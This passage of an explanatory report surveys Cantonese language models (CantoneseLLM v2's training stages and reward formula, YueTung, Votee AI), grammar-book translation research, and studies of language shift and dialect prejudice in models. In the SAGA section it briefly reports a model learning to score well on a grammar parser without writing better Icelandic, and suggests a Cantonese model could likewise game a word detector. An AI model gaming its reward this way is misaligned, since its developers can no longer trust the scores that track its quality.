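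By these standards, some of the drift in the government test is defensible, since standard written Chinese could be a reasonable register for answering a question about patents. An English reply to a Cantonese question is much harder to justify, and the frequent mixtures of Cantonese and Mandarin look more like poor control than a choice. The Arabic results suggest that explicit requests remove much of the drift, but defaults still matter because many people won't think to make them. The charge of standardisation therefore fairly describes what these defaults do, whatever the developers intended, though whether they change how people write is a separate question.

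Correcting the drift can make a model overuse Cantonese. After a first round of training that rewarded using the right language, Cheng and colleagues' larger model wrote 87.1% of its mathematics attempts in Cantonese even when the prompt asked for standard written Chinese. This would be a problem for a Hong Kong student preparing for a written exam.

### Could a model create its own standard Cantonese?

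Written Cantonese varies in spelling and style, and a widely used model could narrow that range by producing the same forms millions of times. Developers have so little text to work with that a few sources, including other models, can have a large influence.

Cheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write 28,478 Cantonese commentaries on Hong Kong news, each in the voice of a fictional person. Gemini also generated the people's occupations, to add variety, but about 65% were restorers of old things, including "old dreams" and "old time", and another 15% had jobs connected with coffee. The team still considers the commentaries useful because their main purpose was to express local news in Cantonese. But the result shows how quickly one model's biases can dominate a corpus. A Gemini model also rated the Cantonese in a later stage of training, without human ratings, and the team plans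 to use the finished models to write more training text.

Correcting drift involves deciding what counts as good Cantonese. The team's reward gave full credit for distinctively Cantonese wording but only 55% for text that would be correct in either variety, which could teach a model to sound more colloquial than people do. Text with many simplified characters could earn nothing, although some Cantonese speakers write that way. The report also calls 剩下 ("left over") incorrect and praises 剩返 and 剩低. Many Hong Kong speakers would agree, but a model that applies such judgements in every reply spreads them to more people than most dictionaries do.

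A shared written standard could also help Cantonese by making text easier to search, teach and use for training. Lau and colleagues at Google argue that people who build speech collections should plan for standardization openly, by specifying the spelling and dialect they want, and that communities could use the process to develop their languages. Cantonese speakers could then debate whether to write 畀 or 俾 for "give" before developers settle the question through their choice of training data.

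## How can a model be built for a language with little text?

Training a language model from scratch takes trillions of tokens, far more than Cantonese has, so developers usually start with an open-weight model that already handles English and Mandarin and train it further. CantoneseLLM v2 is a useful example because Cheng and colleagues tested it throughout its five stages of development and reported what each stage damaged. They adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion (8B) and 30 billion (30B) parameters.

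The scores below are averages on the multiple-choice parts of HKCanto-Eval.

| Stage | What it added | What it broke or couldn't supply | 8B score | 30B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen3 | | | 67.36 | 76.30 |
| 1. Continued pre-training | Local knowledge, Cantonese vocabulary | Following instructions | tested differently | tested differently |
| 2. Chat vector | Following instructions | Reasoning in Cantonese | 69.51 | 74.36 |
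| 3. Fine-tuning | Translating and sorting text | Shortened or removed the reasoning | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| 4. Preference training | Restored the 8B model's reasoning section | Made models ignore formatting instructions | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| 5. Reinforcement learning | Reasoning in Cantonese, much of the lost accuracy | Full recovery of the 8B model | 62.80 | 73.16 |

### Continued pre-training

The team trained each model on about 2.8 passes through its corpus of 784 million tokens. On a version of the test suited to models that can't yet follow instructions, the 8B model's average rose from 63.07 to 65.12, and its score on local culture rose from 61.11 to 66.27. The 30B model, which already handled Cantonese better, gained less than a point.

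More training on a small corpus can make a model worse. The team trained the 30B model eight times with different learning rates, which control how much each step changes the parameters. At the highest rate, the model predicted the Cantonese corpus best, which is how developers often judge training, but it scored 67.65 on the test, slightly worse than before training. The best score, 68.47, came from a run with a lower rate that predicted the corpus less well. At the higher rates, the model was fitting the corpus at the expense of general knowledge.

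The team also kept Qwen3's token vocabulary. Adding Cantonese tokens would have reduced the computation needed to process the language, but the model would have had to learn those tokens from very little text.

### The chat vector

After this stage, the models could continue a passage but couldn't reliably answer a question. Teaching them would normally require a large set of example conversations or a fluent teacher model, and the team knew of no open-weight model that wrote colloquial Cantonese. It used subtraction instead, a method that Shih-Cheng Huang and colleagues had published in 2024:

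chat vector = θ_instruct − θ_base

θ_merged = θ_cpt + chat vector

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters. θ_base is Alibaba's base model, θ_instruct is the version Alibaba trained to follow instructions, and θ_cpt is the base model after the team's continued pre-training. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model and 0.47 in the instruction-following one, so the chat vector for that parameter is −0.03. If training on Hong Kong text raised the base value to 0.56, the merged model gets 0.56 − 0.03 = 0.53.

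The method assumes that the changes that teach a model to follow instructions are largely separate from those that teach it a language. This held well enough for the 8B model, which beat Alibaba's version by about two points without further training. The 30B model lost about two points, mostly on general knowledge in English, where about 4% of its responses ran on. The merged models reasoned in the same language as Alibaba's and, like them, couldn't translate well between Cantonese and standard written Chinese.

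### Fine-tuning that damaged the reasoning

The team next fine-tuned the models on 74,865 examples to teach them to translate, judge text quality and reason in Cantonese, but both models got much worse, for different reasons.

Qwen3 8B can answer with or without a reasoning trace. To preserve that option, the team removed the trace from a quarter of the training examples. The model then learned to skip reasoning too often, leaving the reasoning section empty in 64.5% of its responses to a large set of prompts.

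The 30B model still reasoned, but on eight test prompts the average length of its reasoning fell from 1,442 tokens to 158. In the team's Cantonese training examples, the reasoning averaged 138 tokens for translation exercises and 699 for other tasks, while two sets with English reasoning averaged 3,336 and 2,635. Some shortening was welcome, since Alibaba's version used about a thousand tokens on primary-school arithmetic, but the model also reasoned less on harder problems.

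The 30B model's benchmark average fell by 12.46 points. A quarter of its responses to those questions ran to the limit of 16,384 tokens. Some reached the right answer early, then repeated themselves with phrases such as 但係等等 ("but wait"). Its score on local culture hardly changed, while its score on general knowledge in English fell by 23 points. The model had probably kept most of its knowledge but could no longer finish its answers.

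### Preference training

The fourth stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Each fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the answers, and the team selected 12,204 pairs for the 8B model and 14,679 for the 30B model.

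The 8B model began reasoning again and regained half of what it had lost. The 30B model gained only 2.27 points, mostly because fewer of its responses ran on until they hit the length limit.

But the team had required the preferred answer in each pair to be longer than the rejected one. The benchmark's instructions are to reply with a single letter, and 99% of responses did so after the merge, 70% after fine-tuning and only 10% after preference training. The scoring program looks for the letter at the start of the response, so it marked some correct answers wrong. The team believes its scores from preference training onward are too low by an unknown amount.

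### Rewarding a right answer in the right language

In the final stage, the models practised tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic and programming. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The score is:

R = m_lang × g_fmt × (0.5 × r_task + 0.5 × r_aux)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
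| R | The total reward for one answer |
| m_lang | A multiplier from 0 to 1 for language and script. When the prompt calls for Cantonese, text in Traditional characters gets 1 if it is Cantonese or mixed, 0.55 if it would be correct in either variety and 0.1 if it is standard written Chinese. Text mainly in Latin letters gets 0, and many simplified characters also reduce the multiplier, to 0 at worst. |
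| g_fmt | 1 if the output begins with exactly one non-empty reasoning section, otherwise 0 |
| r_task | The task score, such as 1 for a correct number and 0 for a wrong one |
| r_aux | The average of three scores from 0 to 1, for words that mark steps in the reasoning, the length of the reasoning and the length of the response |

Suppose four answers all have the right format and an r_aux of 0.8. The last column shows what each would earn if language were a fourth score averaged into r_aux (1 for Cantonese, 0 for standard written Chinese) rather than a multiplier.

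| Answer | Calculation | Reward | Reward with language added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Cantonese | 1 × 1 × (0.5 + 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| Wrong, in Cantonese | 1 × 1 × (0 + 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| Correct, in standard written Chinese | 0.1 × 1 × (0.5 + 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, in standard written Chinese | 0.1 × 1 × (0 + 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.30 |

If language were one of four scores in an average that counted for half the total, its weight would be 1/8. Using Cantonese could then add at most 0.125, while a correct answer would add 0.5. A model that reasoned better in standard written Chinese would score highest by using it. Multiplying by the language score removes that incentive, because no amount of accuracy makes up for using the wrong language.

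The reward ranks a wrong answer in Cantonese far above a correct one in standard written Chinese, but most people with a maths problem would prefer the correct one. This ranking makes sense only if the model can eventually learn to answer correctly in Cantonese. The multiplier also relies on a word detector, which can't recognise Mandarin word order.

The team started with 7,473 arithmetic problems, half of them in Cantonese, then moved to six kinds of task. For the 30B model, it dropped problems that an earlier version had always or never solved, because training reinforces the better answers to each problem, and no answer is better when all are right or all are wrong. Some English tasks involved following rules that make no sense in Chinese, such as rules about capital letters. The team dropped nine such types of rule and added thirteen others, including rules about sentence-final particles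 and rhymes in Jyutping.

Three attempts to train the 30B model on the six tasks failed. In one of them, the reward on held-out problems climbed higher than in the run that eventually succeeded, but the model's output was becoming less varied. A rising reward therefore did not guarantee that training was going well.

### What the finished model gained and lost

| Part of HKCanto-Eval | Unmodified Qwen3 30B | After the chat vector | Final model |
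|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, in English | 86.65 | 80.71 | 84.26 |
| General knowledge, in Cantonese | 82.52 | 80.26 | 76.24 |
| Academic and professional exams | 86.70 | 85.59 | 83.70 |
| Local culture | 68.65 | 70.24 | 65.06 |
| Linguistic questions | 57.00 | 55.00 | 56.50 |
| Average | 76.30 | 74.36 | 73.16 |

The final 30B model reasons and answers in Cantonese, but it scores lower than unmodified Qwen3 in every category. The largest gap is on general knowledge in Cantonese. The 8B model's score on local culture rose from 57.94 to 66.67 after the merge, but later training lowered it to 58.33. The formatting problem may explain some of these losses.

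The team says the models also became better at translation and at judging text, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. Its evidence that the models reason in Cantonese comes from eight test prompts and from records made during training. In those records, the 8B model's language multiplier came close to 1 on every kind of task except programming, where it stopped at 0.76. The 30B model's reasoning on the test prompts remained short, averaging 155 tokens.

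Reinforcement learning took most of the computing, at 1,697 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) for the two models, or 2,472 including failed runs. Fine-tuning and preference training together used 283 GPU-hours, and continued pre-training took another 302 hours on Google's own chips. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would cost about $8,000, excluding salaries, data processing and fees for commercial models.

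Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only one full attempt at most stages after continued pre-training, apart from failed runs. It is therefore hard to know how much of each result came from the method and how much from the particular settings. A commercial model, not Cantonese speakers, judged the preference data, and people wrote or checked only 131 of the reasoning examples.

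### YueTung and Votee AI

Jiang and colleagues built YueTung with a shorter process, training Qwen2.5 7B on the raw text in their YueData corpus and then fine-tuning it on the corpus's examples. Training took about three weeks on eight GPUs of an older type, or roughly 4,000 GPU-hours.

YueTung's results look much better than CantoneseLLM v2's. On arithmetic problems in Cantonese, YueTung scored 84.65%, compared with 63.84% for the original Qwen model and 81.12% for GPT-4. On science and technology questions, it scored 93.01%, compared with 83.72% for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model.

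These scores deserve caution. Forum threads and restaurant reviews are an unlikely source of so much scientific knowledge, and a model with 7 billion parameters would not normally beat one ten times its size from the same family. The team says it kept test questions out of the pre-training text, but similar questions in the fine-tuning data could still have raised the scores. The arithmetic gain is easier to explain because the fine-tuning data included mathematics problems that the team translated into Cantonese. Software scored all four Cantonese tests, so the results give little indication of whether a Hong Kong reader would find YueTung's writing natural.

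Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, sells Cantonese models to banks, universities and government departments. It retrains open-weight models from companies such as Meta and Alibaba, according to *Without local languages, ‘AI is essentially useless’* (Gordon, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune. Votee's models have around 70 billion parameters. The chief executive, Pak-Sun Ting, estimates that training uses between 500 million and 1 billion tokens and costs roughly $250,000.

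Votee's Cantonese data grew from 100 million tokens to more than 500 million. The data came from websites, including that of the public broadcaster RTHK, and from universities, volunteers, the company's earlier data business and text that Votee generated. These figures are the company's own, and the article includes no independent test of its models.

Votee is also not independent of the academic work. It sponsored HKCanto-Eval, employs one of the people who built CantoneseLLM v2, and paid for that project's GPU time and commercial models. These ties don't discredit the results, which are hardly flattering, but they do mean that much of the public evidence on Cantonese models comes from one small group.

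### Learning from another model's Cantonese

All three projects trained on synthetic data, which is text that developers deliberately generate or translate with a model. Cheng's team had little choice but to use it for reasoning, because native Cantonese examples were so scarce. The team took reasoning traces from models such as Kimi K2.5 and used Gemini to translate half of them into Cantonese.

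The student may pick up the teacher's mistakes in usage. Cantonese has two common ways of saying "thank you", 多謝 for a gift or a compliment and 唔該 for a service or a small favour, such as holding a door. Thanking a waiter with 多謝 sounds odd and may seem sarcastic. Mandarin speakers use 謝謝 in all of these situations, so a teacher that relies on Mandarin could easily choose the wrong word and pass the error on in thousands of examples.

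Cheng's team wrote 19 questions and answers about points like this by hand, then had a Gemini model write 112 more from hints that people had checked. One hint explained that 緊 marks an action in progress and 住 a continuing state, so 着緊衫 means "putting on clothes" and 着住衫 means "wearing clothes". This is a sensible way to get more examples from an expert's limited time, but the 131 examples made up only about 0.2% of the distinct examples in the fine-tuning data.

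A teacher model can pass on other traits too. Companies often withhold their models' full reasoning, and the team suspects this is why some of its generated dialogues came with such short traces. Still, a model can learn something about reasoning in Cantonese from a translated trace, so the objection is a better argument for having Cantonese speakers check the data than for abandoning it.

For Yiddish, books were a better alternative. Katz and colleagues continued Llama's training on their hand-picked corpus, mixed with a little English, using a single GPU for about 207 hours. The model averaged 62.6 across 14 evaluations, compared with 56.8 for the original Llama. Replacing some of the English with German and Hebrew, or adding those languages along with Russian and Polish, did not consistently improve the results. The model has not yet been trained to hold a conversation.

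Linguists' software can also replace a teacher model as the judge of a model's output. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) used parsers, programs that analyse a sentence's grammar, to choose between a model's own continuations of a text. In Icelandic, the share of continuations that a parser could analyse rose from 70.4% to 88.7%. The rise was smaller, from 75.8% to 80.3%, when measured with a different parser not used in training. Native speakers preferred the new model in 80% of the comparisons in which they had a preference.

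Another training method raised the first parser's score to 82.7% while the independent score fell to 71.8%, so the model had learned to score well on the first parser without writing better Icelandic. A Cantonese model could likewise learn to score well on a word detector without writing better Cantonese, which is a good reason to have native speakers read its output.

### Translating from a grammar book

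Many languages have too little text even for continued pre-training, but more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. In 2024 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could translate a language it had never seen when given a grammar book in its prompt. They used Kalamang, a Papuan language with a 500-page grammar. The method had modest success, which seemed to show that a model could learn a language from a linguist's explanations.

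In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book had helped. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched human ones.

| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
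| Only its translated sentences and words | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only its explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Its sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The translated examples made up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for almost all of the improvement. In translation into Kalamang, a much shorter prompt with about 800 tokens of example sentences scored 38.9, higher than a prompt containing the whole book, and a small translation model that the team fine-tuned on the book's sentences came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book. The test used only 100 sentences and no fluent speaker judged the results, but the team found a similar pattern in Nepali and Guarani.

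*Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reports two likely reasons from later research: models have trouble finding the rule that applies to a sentence, and they struggle to apply complex rules. A whole grammar also makes a long prompt. For *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), researchers scanned a 373-page grammar of Kanuri, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours, and corrected the scan by hand. The resulting text was more than 300,000 tokens long.

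Models can learn to use such material better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, then rewarded good translations. A model trained and tested with all three scored 34.6 on a similar scale when translating from English into Kalamang. Removing the grammar passages reduced the score to 33.2, removing the examples to 27.3 and removing the dictionary to 26.3.

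The training method also mattered. On five languages absent from the training data, one model's average score was 18 before training, 27 after reinforcement learning and only 9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made the model better at the languages it was trained on but worse at using reference material for new ones.

The source of the examples also matters. In *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026), translation into very small languages scored an average of 30.40 with sentences extracted from archival books and 38.81 with examples from the same kind of text as the test. For a community with limited time, translating a few thousand useful sentences and finishing the dictionary would probably improve machine translation more than writing a longer grammar. The grammar remains valuable to linguists and learners.

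Even the better systems are unreliable. One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". The model that Šnajdr and colleagues trained translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" when it had its reference material. Without that material, it produced a fluent but completely wrong translation, "Rustam sees and hears the sound".

### Are separate local models still needed?

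Cheng and colleagues' model took five stages of work and scores lower than Alibaba's own version, which strengthens the argument that Cantonese no longer needs its own models. Supplying Cantonese documents with the question is also a simpler way to fill many gaps in local knowledge.

Supporters of local models often cite privacy and control. A hospital or government office may need to process confidential documents on its own computers, which rules out the largest commercial models. Ting argues that no country should depend on a supplier that can switch off its AI. But an organisation can also download unmodified Qwen3 and run it privately, so these arguments support open-weight models in general more than Cantonese ones. The Cantonese projects are also only partly independent, because they rely on Alibaba's or Meta's models, and CantoneseLLM v2 relied on Google's as well for much of its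 data. Ting admits that owning the whole supply chain would be very difficult.

The case is stronger when the language of the output matters. A small model that dependably writes Cantonese could turn a more capable model's answers into Cantonese, as Ting suggests for governments. It could also produce training text without commercial fees. Katz and colleagues' Yiddish model is meant to help researchers search Holocaust testimonies and old newspapers, and it beat others of its size at finding names in both. They didn't compare it with the largest commercial models, so its advantage may be smaller than it looks.

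A separate Cantonese model for answering general questions is therefore hard to justify on present evidence. Cantonese text, tests and grading programs are easier to justify, because any developer can use them, including the companies that make the largest models. They also remain useful when a better base model appears. A team with the corpus and access to 64 of Google's chips can then repeat the continued pre-training in two to three hours, and adding the chat vector takes no training.

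## Do models change which language people use and how they speak it?

Pak-Sun Ting, Votee AI's chief executive, told Gordon that English-language AI is creating a "typewriter moment" for other languages, in which English makes people so much more productive that they abandon their own language. Ting sells Cantonese models and so has an interest in the claim, and the article offers no data to support it. The hypothesis is testable. For it to hold, AI must work noticeably better in English, people must respond by using English with it, and the habit must then spread to their conversations with other people, especially their children.

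The incentive to switch to English depends on the user's language. The best models answer general-knowledge questions almost as well in Cantonese as in English, so a Hong Kong user would gain little from switching, while a Zulu speaker might gain much more.

AI could also affect a language that people still use. It might supply wording from a dominant variety, or put people who write in dialect at a disadvantage by rating them poorly.

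### Which language people use with AI

People may not use AI if it works badly in their language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared 147 countries and economies using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries whose dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere.

Many of the low-resource countries are also poor, so the team controlled for income per head, electricity, internet access and the age of the population. The gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8), which is still about a fifth of the low-resource countries' actual rate. Three other statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but two of the three confidence intervals included zero. Few countries with higher-resource languages closely resemble the low-resource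 ones, so the evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of countries. After weighting for similarity, the comparison group carried about as much information as 21 countries.

These controls don't isolate the effect of language, because the model leaves out schooling, literacy, types of jobs and how many people know English as a second language, all of which could affect AI use. The team acknowledges the problems with literacy and second languages. It also gave each country a single dominant language, so Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, although many people there speak African languages at home. China also counts as high-resource, which hides its Cantonese speakers. Other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps, so the result doesn't depend on this classification.

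Even a perfect estimate of this gap would not show that people are switching languages, since someone who avoids AI because it handles Wolof badly has lost a useful tool but has not given up Wolof.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to be higher than the estimated share of the population that knew English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower than that estimate.

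Use of other languages was also related to how well models handled them. Most languages in which models averaged below about 65 on a knowledge test were used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that, use generally rose with the score. Models averaged 64.6 in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 in those of Africa.

The typewriter hypothesis predicts this, but other explanations fit too. If English is more common among users than in the population, the users can't be typical of their countries. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, and a student who studies in English may write to a chatbot in English even if it handles other languages well. Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and models have improved since 2024.

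Other records show the same dominance of English. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 prompts from an older public chat log and found that 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. It attributes this to a user base of English-speaking early adopters. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots about their identity, most Hindi-speaking participants reported using AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish.

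None of these records shows what people would have written without AI. A Cantonese speaker who types a question in standard written Chinese may be following a habit learned at school. Researchers can detect switching only if they know which languages the same person uses elsewhere.

For *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), Bush, Minnaar and colleagues collected this information from 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba. Many people on these Caribbean islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, spelled Papiamentu on Curaçao and Papiamento on Aruba.

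| Setting | Language students most often named | Share naming it |
|---|---|---|
| With friends | Papiamentu/o | 83.3% |
| With family | Papiamentu/o | 73.8% |
| At university | Dutch | 59.5% |
| With AI | English | 66.7% |

English was the leading language only when the students used AI. Before answering these questions, they had held two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. Papiamentu/o and Spanish together made up 14.9% of messages about university life and 23.6% of those about local food and culture, but the difference was not statistically significant across the whole group. The chatbot always opened in English, which probably encouraged English replies. However, it was instructed to answer in whatever language the student used, so students who stayed in English chose to.

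This is the clearest evidence so far that people may use a different language with AI than with those close to them. It doesn't establish why. The students may have expected better answers in English, or they may have been used to English on computers. The study also gives no sign that English had spread to their friendships or families. In Kornai's terms, English has taken over a new area of life, while Papiamentu/o remains secure in the old ones.

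Improvements to models offer a better test of Ting's hypothesis. If poor performance makes people switch to English, some should return to their own language when a new model handles it much better. Researchers could follow the same users before and after such a release, and compare them with speakers of languages in which the model had barely improved. If people kept using English, that would suggest a lasting habit or a reason unrelated to the model's quality.

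### Do people pick up a model's wording?

The best-known experiment on writing suggestions, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, took place entirely in English. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. They randomly assigned 65 participants to receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

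The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and style. This is a small-to-moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Indians' writing with suggestions was 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unassisted Americans, while Americans' writing with suggestions was 0.12 closer to that of unassisted Indians.

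The change went beyond subject matter. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6% of texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. On the emails, which didn't need to mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Descriptions of Diwali, a Hindu festival, also became more generic. One unassisted writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted one wrote of family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

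The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the similarity result, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them. GPT-4o also supplied 53% of the characters in the texts Indians wrote with its help, so much of the convergence comes from the model's own prose. The experiment shows that suggestions change the text people submit, but it did not test whether the Indian participants wrote differently afterwards without help.

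Speech is a better test of lasting change than writing, because people in unscripted conversation can't paste in a model's words. In the 2026 update of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched 824,634 largely unscripted English podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release.

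In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was only 9% in a sample covering all subjects, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. The word later dropped below its expected level, after people began to associate it with AI and newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than expected.

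The same team tested in an experiment whether talking to a chatbot could cause such changes. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 native English speakers, using one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect is large, and random assignment makes the cause clear, but the experiment measured it only minutes later and used words that participants already knew.

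These results may not apply to Cantonese. Hong Kong people have read 現在 ("now") in books and newspapers all their lives and still say 而家. This diglossia gives them long practice in keeping written forms out of speech. They may also avoid a word that sounds Mandarin, as English speakers seem to have turned against "delve". But a chatbot is more conversational than a newspaper, and a voice assistant could bring Mandarin vocabulary directly into spoken Cantonese.

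Researchers could test part of this with the picture game. A Cantonese-speaking chatbot could call a fridge 雪櫃, the usual Hong Kong word, with half the participants and 冰箱, the Mandarin word, with the other half. Researchers would then record what participants called a fridge that day and a month later. A lasting rise in the use of 冰箱 would be direct evidence of standardisation pressure on speech, though it would not show that people were giving up Cantonese.

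### How models judge people who use dialect

People often drop a dialect because others look down on it. A model that marks down job applications or essays in dialect would add to that pressure. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues raised this risk in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a study of African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only their dialect indicated it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback.

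Newer models show the same prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each with a standard American English version and an African American English version that had the same content.

| Question about the text or writer | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models showing this direction |
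|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77.4 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated? | −68.8 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15.3 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9.1 points | 18 of 19 |

The first result is the hardest to interpret, because a model that calls dialect "unprofessional" may reflect a convention that many employers hold. The hiring question is more troubling because it requires a judgement of the person. In a separate test, the models rated people with names common among Black Americans as slightly more hireable than those with names common among white Americans. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for and left the one triggered by dialect.

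German dialects provide a comparison in which race is not the main issue. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, gave ten models Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian, alongside standard German versions. In one task, a model assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the two writers. Five of the adjectives fitted a stereotype, such as "uneducated", and five its opposite. The team scored the answers as follows:

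bias = a/(a + b) + d/(c + d) − 1

| Symbol | Number of adjectives |
|---|---|
| a | "Educated" words given to the standard German writer |
| b | "Uneducated" words given to the standard German writer |
| c | "Educated" words given to the dialect writer |
| d | "Uneducated" words given to the dialect writer |

Suppose a model gives each writer five words, four that match the stereotype and one that doesn't. The score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. The maximum is 1, and random assignment would average about 0.

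GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 on education. In a second task, it recommended jobs, such as psychiatrist or farmworker, to the two writers. It scored 0.91, which means it gave the dialect writer the job associated with less education more than 95% of the time. Random spelling and word errors in standard German generally produced a weaker bias, so the models were not just reacting to unusual text. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

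The design probably overstates the bias in ordinary use, because the models had to choose between two people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) makes this point, but it also found bias against African American English when models judged texts one at a time. Telling the models which dialect a writer used made the bias worse, as it usually did in the German study. Hofmann's team found a different effect when it named a person's race, which suggests that developers have done less to train models against prejudice about dialect than about race.

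The stereotypes also vary with the dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested models in a housing scenario and found that they associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", and Nigerian Pidgin with "foreign". None of these studies tested Cantonese. A model may treat a Hong Kong writer differently from a Bavarian one, especially since Cantonese is a majority language with institutional support.

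The studies also measure only how models judge dialect speakers, not whether those speakers change how they write or talk as a result. Human employers already discriminate, and Bui and colleagues cite research showing that German dialect speakers earn less. To show that AI adds to the pressure to drop dialect, researchers would have to test whether applicants use less dialect when they expect a model, rather than a person, to read their work. They would also need to know whether expecting a model changes how anyone speaks outside the application.

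### What dialect speakers want

Speakers may welcome tools for their dialect without wanting a machine to write it for them. In autumn 2023, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about which tools they would find useful (*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, 2024).

| Possible tool | In favour |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
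| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Dictation from dialect into standard German | 61% |
| Dictation from dialect into written dialect | 58% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for dialect | 25% |

Respondents were more interested in machines that understand their dialect than in machines that answer in it. Some feared that a machine would get their variety wrong. Nearly two-thirds opposed a standard spelling, and several worried that a spellchecker would replace their local forms with an arbitrary standard. Even people who want their dialect to survive might therefore not welcome a model that imposes its own version of it.

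About 31% said they would use their dialect more if suitable tools existed, and 54% thought such tools would make it more attractive to young people. These figures suggest that AI could help, but they measure intentions and opinions. The sample was also unrepresentative, since about a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect.

A search of one large archive of research papers found no similar survey of Cantonese speakers. The 46 Swiss respondents may be the nearest comparison, because they too generally speak one variety and write another. Of these, 87% wanted assistants that understood their dialect, and they were keener than most German and Austrian respondents on dictation into either variety. Hong Kong users might also want to speak Cantonese and choose the written form of the output, but a survey would be needed to find out.

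### The missing evidence on children

The main gap in the evidence is whether language models affect which language parents pass on to their children. A search of the same archive found no study that measured this, although one may exist elsewhere. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) makes a theoretical argument that a language's strength online is becoming critical to its long-term survival.

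A randomised trial could test the link directly. Researchers could recruit families in Guangzhou who speak both Cantonese and Putonghua, have children aged three to six and already plan to use an AI storytelling app. One group would get the app in Cantonese, another would get it in Putonghua, and a third would wait two years for it. The app would have to be equally good in both languages, or researchers could not separate the effect of the language from the effect of a better product.

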